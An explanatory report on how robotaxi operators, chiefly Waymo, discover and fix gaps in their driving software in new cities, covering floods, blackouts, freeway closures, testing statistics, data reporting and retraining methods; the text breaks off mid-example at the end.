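Suppose losing a car to a flood is 500 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then stop whenever *p*, the chance that the water is deep, is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. At that threshold, it will stop for shallow water 499 times for every deep flood it avoids. To people watching, the car will seem to be refusing to cross a puddle. Engineers can reduce these stops without adding danger only by giving the car a better estimate of the depth, from its sensors or from records of where water collects.

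In September 2026 Waymo resumed service in San Antonio. It had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjusted its alerts to react faster to changing weather, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Two months later the problem appeared in San Francisco, the city where Waymo's cars have the most experience. On 18 November, 2.31 inches (59 millimetres) of rain fell downtown, nearly nine-tenths of November's average. The city's mayor said at least five Waymos stopped in flooded streets. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not pause the service until after 11 a.m. One passenger's car stopped in a flooded intersection, and remote staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. These details come from Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó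 San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

The cars in San Francisco may have made the opposite error from the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as apparently unable or unwilling to drive through water, but it is hard to tell from a video whether a car is disabled or has stopped as designed. In either case, years of driving in San Francisco in ordinary weather had not prepared the fleet for rain that the city rarely gets.

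Waymo stopped the service before the next storms, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping early avoids both errors, but passengers lose the service and the company has to act on forecasts that may be wrong.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymos stopped in intersections with their hazard lights flashing. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of them was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit (2026).

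Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to a Waymo statement reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

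At a later hearing, Waymo told the city that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its entire fleet, then more than 2,500 cars. The city heard of 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. Some cars had also lost contact with the company because the mobile network failed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blackout, each reaches a dark signal after every 4 minutes of driving, and each request takes one of the 70 workers one minute. All of these figures except the 70 workers are invented.

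When one signal in ten triggers a request, each car sends one every 40 minutes, and the fleet sends about 20 a minute. The 70 workers answer immediately, so each car stops for one minute and about 20 cars are stopped at any moment.

**Half of the signals trigger a request.** Each car sends a request every 8 minutes, so the fleet at first sends 100 a minute. The workers can answer only 70, so the number of stopped cars rises until 240 are waiting. The other 560 then send 70 requests a minute, which the workers can keep up with. Each stopped car waits nearly three and a half minutes.

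Cars send requests five times as often in the second case, but twelve times as many are stopped. The result would probably be worse in real traffic, since a stopped car can block others. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University. It argued that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that handles each car separately.

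Dark traffic signals are normally rare, but during the blackout the cars met them everywhere for a few hours. The cars mostly handled a single dark signal well, but Waymo had set up its remote assistance as if requests would arrive one at a time. A power cut could cause the same problem in any city. It was more visible in San Francisco because Waymo had so many cars there, and a company with ten cars in a new city might have gone through the same blackout without a queue of requests.

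Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and new training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but the cars will then make more decisions on their own at intersections where human drivers may not be taking turns.

Experts disagreed about the lesson. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the regulators, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a phone signal but that the rules required them to have a connection. Riggs's point applies to cars that had lost contact, but Waymo's account suggests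 that many were connected and waiting for an answer. Cummings's proposal would help the waiting cars if the backup staff could start within minutes.

Waymos contributed to gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations. Mayor Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A fix for dark traffic signals would not necessarily help with crowds and closed streets, though the effect on other drivers is similar.

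### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA said Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to recognise construction zones and avoid them. This suggests the existing software did not reliably recognise closures. The pavement and lane lines may not have changed since Waymo mapped the road, so that only cones, signs or barriers show that the lane is shut.

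The problem came back on 17 November, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The department also cited incidents involving emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state, so it evidently did not treat the problem as specific to one road in California.

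The type of road was new, more than the city. A mistake that might stop a car on a city street can send it past workers at high speed on a freeway. Roadworks also move from week to week, so a car can meet a new closure on a freeway it used the day before.

At the end of November, Waymo issued two further recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned the closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second fault resembles the one with school buses, where the cars also stopped and then moved off too soon. The cause may be similar too, with another aim in the planner outweighing the instruction to wait, or the cars may have misread the officer's gesture.

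## How do operators find out what their cars do not know about a new city?

Waymo enters a new city in stages. People first drive its cars manually, then supervise the software as it drives. They leave the car only after the company has compared the software's performance with an earlier standard. These stages catch differences that are common or that someone thinks to look for. Operators learn about many other differences after launch, from remote workers, passengers, cyclists, fire crews and crash reports.

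### From hand-driven cars to driverless ones

In January 2025 Waymo announced test visits, which it calls road trips, to ten or more cities. Babu reported in *Alphabet’s Waymo to Test Its Autonomous Driving Technology in 10 New Cities* that the company planned to send fewer than ten cars to each city and have people drive them by hand for a couple of months. The drivers would start in the densest and most complex areas, including city centres and freeways.

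Waymo chose some of these cities because they were difficult. Las Vegas has dense traffic and crowded drop-off areas outside its casinos, according to Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025* (2025). Waymo chose San Diego because it resembles Phoenix, where the company already carried passengers, so testing there could show whether the software drove well without much local experience. Nick Rose, a product manager at Waymo, said that some things in a new American city are "subtly different" and that the company wanted to see how the software handled them "out of the box", according to SlashGear's *Waymo Is Spreading To More Cities*. Fire trucks and ambulances, for example, vary in appearance between cities and states.

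The hand-driven cars also record the streets for the map. A Waymo spokesman told KSAT that this is one of the first steps in a launch (*Waymo's driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders*, 2026).

Next, the software drives with a trained specialist at the wheel. Waymo says these specialists give its engineers feedback on the driving and flag anything unusual about the area. They can report things that nobody had planned to measure, such as drivers who turn left ahead of oncoming traffic. But they may miss some local differences, because someone who grew up in the city may not find its habits odd and a visitor may not know its traffic laws.

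The process can take a year or more. Waymo's cars arrived in Detroit in November 2025 and later began driving there without specialists, at first giving rides only to employees. An industry analyst expected the service to open to the general public early in 2027, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). In July 2026, a year and a half after announcing its visits to Las Vegas and San Diego, Waymo (2026) said it would soon remove the specialists in both cities.

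An operator can receive a state permit before it finishes this work. California added Sacramento to Waymo's approved area in November 2025, but Waymo only began what it called the "initial phase" of manual driving there in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

### A virtual copy of the city

While the cars are on the road, Waymo's engineers also test the software in a virtual copy of the new city. Waymo's *Simulation City* explains how to build this copy before the software has driven there. Engineers upload a map, then add a simulated Waymo car and other road users. Where they have no recordings of local behaviour, they estimate it from Waymo's driving elsewhere and from other data.

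The simulation picks each road user's behaviour at random from a range of possibilities. For example, a driver following the Waymo too closely towards an intersection brakes in time in most runs, but in some runs is distracted and does not. As the engineers run more variations, the mix of outcomes should approach the one on real streets.

This kind of simulation works well for testing an unfamiliar layout, such as a five-way intersection, with ordinary traffic, but badly for testing local habits, because the simulated drivers behave like drivers in the cities that supplied the data. A simulated Pittsburgh with drivers modeled on Phoenix data would have the right streets but probably no "Pittsburgh lefts", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic as the light goes green. The software could pass every test there and still misjudge the first real driver who makes that turn.

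Local recordings can help correct the simulation. Suppose 1% of simulated drivers turn left ahead of oncoming traffic, but the test cars record 10% of real drivers doing so. Engineers then know roughly how to change the simulation. They still need to know how those drivers respond when a Waymo speeds up or brakes, which is harder to learn from a few weeks of driving.

### The comparison before launch

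In every new city, Waymo compares its cars' driving with "a proven baseline", according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*. The company uses the comparison to check that the software drives well enough and to identify local differences. It does not define the baseline, which could be the software's record in an established city or a fixed minimum standard. It also does not say how many miles it requires, which errors it counts, or how far below the baseline results must fall to delay a launch.

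A good average can hide a serious local weakness. Suppose the software makes one error per 1,000 intersections in its established cities. In a new city with calmer traffic, it makes 20 errors per 1,000 when turning right beside a bike lane, but only 0.6 per 1,000 at other intersections. If those turns account for 2% of the total, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 20, or about one per 1,000. The new city's average is almost the same as the baseline, even though cyclists beside those turns face 20 times the usual error rate. To find the problem, engineers have to compare the cities one situation at a time, and somebody has to decide in advance to count right turns beside bike lanes as a separate category.

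Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also expanded in stages. It received a California permit to test with safety drivers in 2015 and one for driverless tests in parts of San Francisco in 2020. By 2022 it could run driverless cars throughout the city, and in 2023 it won approval for an unrestricted paid service, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025).

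Within days of that last approval, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. By then Cruise had been allowed to test in California for eight years, so the city was hardly new to the company. Either its tests had missed these problems or it had considered them acceptable.

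### Signals from the cars

An operator can collect several kinds of evidence that its software is performing poorly. Each kind depends on a different comparison, so a problem that does not show up in one may show up in another.

Operators can compare the software's plans with what human drivers do. While a person drives, the software plans a path in the background without controlling the car. If Uber had done this in San Francisco in 2016, drivers who followed California law would have merged into the bike lane before each right turn, while the software would have planned to stay outside it. A difference of a metre or two at nearly every such corner would have suggested that the software was missing a rule. A single disagreement is much weaker evidence, because two good drivers often choose different gaps or speeds. The method also fails when human drivers make the same mistake as the software,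 as many do at bike lanes.

Engineers can check a car's prediction about a cyclist a few seconds later, once the car has recorded where the cyclist went. The distance between the predicted and actual positions is the prediction error, which engineers can average by neighbourhood and type of road user without labelling anything by hand. Suppose the average error for cyclists' positions three seconds ahead is 0.8 metres in the old city and 1.4 metres in the new one. Local cyclists may behave differently, or the streets may be busier, but either way the engineers know to look more closely at how the car predicts cyclists there. They can't use prediction error to find out that the car's own turn is illegal, because it only measures predictions about other road users.

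A takeover by a safety driver marks a moment when that person did not trust the software to continue. The car might have coped on its own, so engineers have to estimate what it would have done. They can use a simulation in which other road users react to the car's movements. Waymo found that replaying a recording is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react when the car does something different.

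The number of takeovers also depends on how cautious the drivers are and how difficult their routes are. The California DMV used to publish operators' yearly reports of takeovers and other "disengagements", in which the self-driving system switches off. It warned that these reports were not meant for comparing companies. They left out simulations, tests in other states and all driving under a commercial permit. New rules adopted in April 2026 abolished the reports.

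Waymo argues that human supervision can also hide problems, because a person may unconsciously resolve a new situation before it develops. This is plausible, since a safety driver who edges forward to let a cyclist pass may never think to report it. But Waymo also has an interest in making this argument, because it wants to remove its safety drivers. Without them, other people on the street bear more of the risk when the software encounters something new.

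If many driverless cars request help from remote workers at the same corner, the map may be out of date or the layout may be confusing. But a car requests help only when its software detects uncertainty, so a car that turns right illegally with high confidence will not send a request.

Waymo's automated review program, the Critic, searches recordings of millions of miles of driving each week for mistakes, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. It can find errors that the car made with full confidence, but only the kinds its engineers have tuned it to detect. If they have not added Oregon's rule against merging into a bike lane before a right turn, it will not flag a car that does this in Portland.

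### Can software recognise an unfamiliar street?

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. A neural network turns each scene into a list of numbers, *z*, that describes its contents. Engineers calculate the average of these lists over the training scenes, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. They can then score a new scene by its Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far it lies from the average:

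*D*(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − μ)]

If the numbers vary independently, the software expresses each one's difference from its training average in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Suppose *z* has two numbers, the cyclists in view and the width of the traffic lane. The training scenes average 2 cyclists, with a standard deviation of 2, and lanes 3.5 metres wide, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A street with 10 cyclists and a lane of 3.2 metres is 4 standard deviations from the average on the first number and 1 on the second. Its score is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1. If the engineers set the alarm threshold at 3, the software flags the scene.

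Suppose the car comes to a corner in Portland with 2 cyclists and a lane 3.5 metres wide. The score is 0, which means the scene looks as ordinary as possible, but the correct way to turn right is the opposite of the one the car learned in California. The score misses this because it measures only how unusual the scene is, or *P*(*x*), while the rule change affects *P*(*y* | *x*), the correct answer for that scene. A more powerful image model would not help, because nothing in the image shows which state's law applies.

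*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, the 2025 study of shifts in lighting and weather, tested a related method. The method uses large, ready-made image models to turn driving scenes into numbers, then estimates how common similar scenes were in the training data. It recognised unusual scenes better than earlier detectors and also picked out inputs that were likely to cause errors. The tests covered unfamiliar objects and changes in appearance, so the results are encouraging for fog or a strange vehicle but provide little evidence that the method can detect differences in local laws and habits.

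False alarms limit how an operator can use such a detector. Suppose it checks one scene a second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In an eight-hour shift, one car would raise 288 false alarms from 28,800 scenes. The car could not stop for each of them, but engineers could use the scores to choose which recordings to review first.

### How many test miles are enough?

Suppose a situation occurs at random, on average once per 50,000 miles. The chance of never meeting it in *n* miles is:

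*P*(never met) = exp(−*n* ÷ 50,000)

The chance of missing the situation is about 13.5% after 100,000 miles and 5% after 150,000. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day need 150 days to reach 150,000 miles. In two months they cover 60,000 miles, and the chance of missing the situation is still 30%.

Before an ordinary self-driving car can enter commercial service in California, it must be tested for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* proposes that a company drive 2 million miles with safety drivers before it can start a small driverless pilot. The table gives the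 chance of never meeting a given situation under each requirement.

| Average distance between encounters | 25,000 miles (California, to extend an area) | 100,000 miles (California, both test phases) | 2 million miles (San Francisco's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 miles | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50,000 miles | 61% | 13.5% | under 0.1% |
| 500,000 miles | 95% | 82% | 1.8% |

The California figures overstate how much testing any one city gets, because a company can spread its miles across the whole area where it wants to operate.

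The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, and many are not. An operator could drive 150,000 miles in San Antonio over a dry summer and learn nothing about its floods. To learn about them, Waymo would have had to test in heavy rain or use records of which roads flood.

Meeting the situation once may not be enough either. If the software handles it wrongly one time in 20, it makes an error only once per million miles, and the company would need to drive 3 million miles to have a 95% chance of recording at least one error. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance. Waymo's whole fleet, which drove about 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025, would take about ten days, but this would help only if the situation also arose in the cities where it was already driving.

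The same arithmetic applies to deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who advised San Francisco on its proposal, told The Frisc that a company needs 300 million miles without a fatality to be confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have three in that distance, and the chance of having none is exp(−3), again 5%. No operator will drive that far in one city before launch, so operators have to rely on more frequent events in their tests there, such as near misses and unplanned stops.

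### What people outside the company notice

The San Francisco Bicycle Coalition warned Uber about its cars' right turns after a single demonstration ride in 2016. Outsiders can notice such a fault quickly because they judge the car by the rules of the street, including any the engineers left out. Cyclists and fire crews also experience the effects of a bad stop, which the car's records may show as normal.

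In its 2024 letter to the transportation authority, Waymo said it met regularly with the city's police and fire departments and had used their feedback to improve its software when needed. It also takes reports from passengers and local communities.

But outsiders notice only a fraction of what happens. After the blackout of December 2025, the city heard of 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, while Waymo's fleet had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly. The two counts are not directly comparable, since not every long stop was in an intersection. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

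SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the state that local records could not fully show how the stopped cars affected emergency services. It combined Waymo's data on the stops with reports of three occasions when the cars directly affected the fire department's work. It needed both sources because the cars' data gives the time and place of a stop but may not show what the fire crew was trying to do.

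Crash reports have gaps too. The Frisc compared known incidents with the reports that Waymo had filed with the DMV in 2024 and 2025. The reports omitted the collision in which Jenifer Hanki says she hit an open Waymo door, a six-car pile-up that killed a man, and the deaths of a cat and a dog, although Waymo had reported hitting a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner. The city's injury database included Hanki's collision, but the entry did not identify the kind of car or mention a second car, so a researcher searching for crashes involving self-driving cars would not have found it.

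Waymo replied that the DMV's rules applied only to crashes during testing and that most of its California driving was commercial. The DMV agreed that the company did not have to report the cat or the dog. Both animals and Hanki's crash appear in the federal crash database, which has broader rules. Anyone who relied on the state's reports would have missed a serious crash in a bike lane, though the omissions are not evidence that Waymo broke the rules.

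### San Francisco's complaint about missing data

San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, made a broader complaint in 2025, arguing that cities could not assess self-driving cars objectively because regulators did not collect or publish the necessary data. Federal rules required companies to report crashes, but not miles driven, traffic violations, unplanned stops or obstructions of emergency crews. The DMV collected nothing from cars operating under a commercial permit. From January 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission asked for more, including stoppages and citations, but companies requested confidentiality and the first reports were heavily redacted. SFCTA had to use made-up data to demonstrate its proposed permit system.

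In June 2025, SFCTA (2025) asked the DMV to set clear risk thresholds and monitor how well the cars met them. Its own proposal would allow a company in the final stage of a commercial service one unplanned stop of more than two minutes per 8,000 miles and one obstruction of emergency crews per 500,000 miles. By that standard, the blackout's 1,593 stops equal the number allowed over nearly 13 million miles.

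SFCTA chose such measures partly because they can give an early warning. It also set a placeholder limit of 75 injuries per 100 million miles, the national rate for human drivers. A company at that rate would expect 1.5 injuries in 2 million test miles but have a 22% chance of none, so a test without injuries would be weak evidence of safety.

Waymo had already said in the 2024 letter that its public safety site provided more than regulators required, including the miles its cars had driven and unredacted versions of its federal crash reports. This weakens SFCTA's claim that operators' mileage is not public, at least for Waymo. But a company can stop publishing voluntary data, and SFCTA says that in 2025 Waymo stopped disclosing its number of trips in the city. Crash data also includes little about the blocked lanes and confused stops that might show a local weakness before anyone is hurt.

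California's April 2026 rules require companies to report crashes, miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations" to the DMV under both testing and commercial permits. Before then, the department knew about immobilized cars only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

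The new definitions still leave gaps. An immobilisation counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. The Assembly gives the blackout as an example, but also says that Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips. A car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove on would seem not to count, although San Francisco's proposal would count it as an unplanned stop.

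Companies must also report hard braking during tests, along with its location and the type of object that triggered it. These reports could reveal local problems. For example, if test cars repeatedly braked for pedestrians outside the same row of shops, engineers might discover that the cars were mistaking mannequins for people. However, the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes many streets where people walk and cycle.

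Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog told The Frisc that the draft rules improved on the old ones but set no performance standards. It is less clear whether the public wants more data. In a University of California, Berkeley, survey of 811 San Franciscans, fewer than a third wanted more transparency about safety data and real-world testing, though the survey predates the blackout.

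San Francisco has since taken its case to the federal government. The AV Safety Data Act, a bill by California congressman Kevin Mullin, would require companies to publish their mileage, unplanned stops and obstructions of emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA (2026). A House subcommittee considered the bill in January 2026. If it passed, researchers could compare how often these events happen in new and established cities. At present, only the operator can make that comparison in full.

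## How are the gaps closed?

Operators can close some gaps by retraining the software on better data. Others need a correction to the map, a written rule or a decision about the service. Before retraining, engineers have to find a few useful examples among millions of miles of ordinary driving and label them correctly. Afterwards, they have to check that the software has not become worse somewhere else.

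### From discovery to release

In an invented example, an operator is testing in a city where many parents carry children in cargo bikes, which have a large box in front of the rider. The perception software often labels these bikes as pedestrians, so the prediction software forecasts that they will move at walking pace.

The operator first has to limit the danger. It can tell its safety drivers to take over near cargo bikes, as Uber did for right turns in San Francisco. It can also keep its cars off streets where the bikes are common, as Waymo did with roads that were likely to flood. A driverless fleet has no safety drivers, so its operator has to restrict where or when the cars drive.

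Engineers then search the fleet's recordings for more cargo bikes. Cars in other cities have probably passed some without anyone noticing the wrong label. People or automatic labelling software marks each bike's type, position and size. The software runs on computers outside the car and can use the whole recording, so it can correctly label a bike that was ambiguous at 60 metres but later came close. The engineers retrain the model, test it in simulation and put it through a safety review before release. Waymo says it routinely uses the same cycle to improve its software.

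Errors in planning need an extra step, because a recording of a bad turn shows the model what not to do. Waymo therefore generates a better manoeuvre for the same scene and trains the model on that. Its automated reviewer, the Critic, then checks in simulation that the problem is fixed. In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) similarly collected cases in which their driving model needed a takeover and refined the model on them. It had a success rate of 50% on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, which was 15 points better than earlier methods.

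Retraining can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which engineers call forgetting. Suppose the cars in the new city meet 1,000 cargo bikes a week, and retraining raises the share they recognise from 60% to 90%, or 300 more bikes. Elsewhere the fleet meets a million ordinary cyclists a week, and the share it recognises falls from 99.5% to 99.4%, or 1,000 fewer cyclists. Results in the new city would look excellent, but the fleet as a whole would fail to recognise 700 more riders a week than before.

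Engineers have to test the new version on old situations, including rare ones, to check that it hasn't forgotten how to handle them. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) offers a benchmark for measuring forgetting, with 1,000 scenes chosen for elements that are rare in driving datasets. Tests can still miss faults, as with the Waymo release that made cars drive past stopped school buses.

### When more recordings will not help

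Before collecting data, engineers have to work out what kind of gap they are dealing with.

| Gap | What closes it |
|---|---|
| The software labels cargo bikes as pedestrians | Correctly labelled recordings of cargo bikes |
| The map lacks a newly painted bike lane | A new survey of the street and a map update |
| The car turns right in Oregon as California requires | A written rule for each state |
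| The car drops passengers off in bike lanes | A decision about how far passengers should walk |

Some gaps need more than one fix. A written rule can stop a car from merging into a bike lane in Portland, but the software still needs recordings from there to learn how often local drivers break that rule. Waymo had to change its maps, weather alerts and software to deal with floods.

A written rule can also close a gap faster than retraining. If engineers add it to the layer that checks each proposed path, it takes effect at once, but the planner still has to find a legal alternative to any path that breaks the rule.

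### Finding rare examples in old recordings

An operator cannot pay people to label everything its cars record, so engineers often choose to label the objects that the model is least sure about. Many of those are far away or half hidden, and more examples of them help little because the sensors did not collect enough information to identify them. By contrast, the model fails on a cargo bike in plain view only because it has seen too few of them. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, call the distant object "hard" and the unfamiliar one "rare".

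The researchers, who worked at Waymo, developed a way to search for rare objects:

1. They trained a detector on a tenth of the Waymo Open Dataset's training scenes and treated the other nine-tenths as unlabelled.
2. They ran the detector on all the scenes. For each object it found, they took the list of numbers, *x*, with which the network described that object internally.
3. They trained a second model, a normalizing flow, to estimate how common each description was.
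4. They sent the rarest objects to human labellers and left the rest to an automatic labeller.
5. They retrained the detector on both sets of labels.

The flow learns a reversible function, *f*, that turns the irregular cloud of descriptions into a simple bell-shaped one, where probabilities are easy to calculate. With *z* = *f*(*x*), the rareness score is:

*r* = −log *p*(*x*) = −log *p*(*z*) − log |det(d*z*/d*x*)|

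The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the cloud around that object. With natural logarithms, an object whose description is 1,000 times less common than another's scores about 6.9 points higher. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that ordinary scenes form one rounded cloud, but a flow can fit a more complicated shape, such as separate clusters for hatchbacks and vans.

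Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting values and measured how much their confidence scores varied for each object. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.10, but if all five scores are the same, it is 0. They then discarded hard objects, which they defined as those that had 200 or fewer lidar points or were at least 50 metres away.

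To compare the methods, the researchers chose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the unlabelled ones, and counted the vehicles more than 7 metres long. These long vehicles, less than 4% of all vehicles, stood in for rare objects.

| How the tracks were chosen | Share of long vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Flow | 30.6% |
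| Flow, without hard objects | 31.9% |

Retraining on the mined tracks improved detection of long vehicles by 31% over a detector that relied on automatic labels for the unlabelled scenes. With twice as many mined tracks, the detector matched one trained entirely on human labels, although people had labelled only about 16% of the data. Choosing the objects that the detector had got wrong did not help. After retraining on those, it scored 34.1 on long vehicles, compared with 35.5 when the researchers chose tracks at random.

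The flow also gave lower probabilities to vehicles recorded in Kirkland, Washington, an area missing from its training data. An operator could use low probabilities to pick out unfamiliar objects in a new city. However, most of the Kirkland recordings were made in rain, so the weather may have lowered the probabilities.

These results cover only vehicles, and the method would need changes for cyclists. A bicycle reflects far fewer laser pulses than a car at the same distance, so a filter that drops objects with 200 points or fewer would discard many cyclists in plain view.

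Newer methods search for unusual scenes using models trained on images and text from the internet. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), a study from Cruise, used such a model to describe each camera image and reduced the description to keywords. It then counted how often each keyword appeared in the whole collection and scored each street scene by its least common keyword. A picture described as "car, road, cyclist, sofa" would stand out because "sofa" rarely appears in street scenes. Across two sets of general photographs and the Waymo Open Dataset, its searches improved results by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

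Ye and colleagues decided against asking the model directly which images were unusual, because things that are rare on the internet may be common in a fleet's recordings. For example, the fleet may already have thousands of pictures of San Francisco cable cars, and labelling more would waste money.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used large models to judge whole driving scenes as well as single objects. Waymo selected scenes for *WOD-E2E* using fixed rules and searches by Google's Gemini model. The rules for cyclists selected scenes in which a rider lost control near the car or the car met a group of riders. *nuReasoning* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and counted a clip as valuable only if something unusual had made the car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change its behaviour. That condition removes many harmless oddities, but it would also remove an illegal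 right turn across an empty bike lane, because nothing unusual happened and the car drove on as planned.

Engineers can also search recordings using plain-language descriptions, such as "a cyclist passing on the right of a turning car". *SMc2f* (2026) addresses this kind of search. A public challenge for the task supplies 1,000 15-second recordings from six American cities. These searches find only what somebody thinks to ask for, so an operator would still need a method that looks for rare situations of any kind.

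### Letting the software label a new city

Domain adaptation means fitting a trained model to a new setting with few or no new labels. A common form is self-training, which uses the model's own output as labels. An engineer runs the old model on recordings from the new city, keeps the detections with high confidence scores, and trains the model further on them. The retrained model then labels the recordings again, and the cycle repeats.

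Zhang and colleagues tested ST3D, a self-training method, for adapting a detector from Waymo's American recordings to KITTI's German ones. They first trained the detector on the Waymo data, then randomly resized the labelled cars so that it would stop relying on American car sizes. Finally, they trained it on labels it had generated itself for the German recordings. Self-training can make a detector worse as well as better from one pass through the data to the next, so they reported the lowest and highest scores among the versions saved during training.

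| 3D AP on KITTI's easiest cars | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo data only | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| With random resizing | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Then self-trained on all the German training data | 50.9 | 67.3 |
| Then self-trained on a quarter of it (two random samples) | 27.9 | 66.2 |
| Then self-trained on a tenth of it (two random samples) | 44.5 | 77.4 |
| Trained on the German labels | 91.2 | 91.2 |

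The method closed up to four-fifths of the gap without any German labels. But the best score came from the smallest amount of data, which suggests that luck played a large part. An operator could not tell the version that scored 77.4 from the one that scored 44.5 without some correct labels to test them against. So it would make sense for people to label a small set of recordings from each new city, even if the software labels the rest.

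Self-training also made the detector worse on Waymo's recordings. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it had adapted the detector to Germany instead of making it work in more places. This is the forgetting problem again. If an operator installed such a detector across its fleet, detection would improve in one place but get worse in the others.

Wrong labels can reinforce themselves. Suppose the old model correctly labels 40% of the cargo bikes in the new city as "cyclist" and labels the rest as "pedestrian". If nothing in the images separates the two groups, the retrained model will give each cargo bike a 40% probability of being a cyclist. If the labelling program then chooses the more likely type, it will label every cargo bike as a pedestrian in the next round. The model will then always be wrong about cargo bikes, and more confident. If it had started at 60%, the same process would have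 made it always right.

Self-training is therefore most useful for things that the model already recognises more often than not. The Waymo experiment on rare objects supports this. Jiang and colleagues report that a detector trained largely on automatic labels did about as well on ordinary vehicles as one trained on human labels, but on long vehicles it scored 43.6, while the detector trained on human labels scored 60.2. Having people label the rare objects and software label the common ones puts human effort where the automatic labels are least reliable.

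Another safeguard is to combine the labels of several detectors trained on different datasets, as in the Munich bicycle study. Such detectors are less likely to make the same mistake, though they can still all mislabel a cargo bike if none of those datasets includes one.

### Choosing what to upload

A self-driving car records far more data than it can send. *Data Games* (Akcin, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that one car's cameras and lidars can produce more than 20 gigabytes a second, while a typical 5G network carries 10 gigabits a second, shared among several users. Sending all the raw data would take at least 16 times that capacity. Each car has to choose a small sample to send, and the sample that looks best for one car may not be best for the fleet.

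Akcin and colleagues illustrate this with two cars and two classes of image. The target is 120 examples of each class, and the fleet starts with none. The following figures are invented to show how the choice works.

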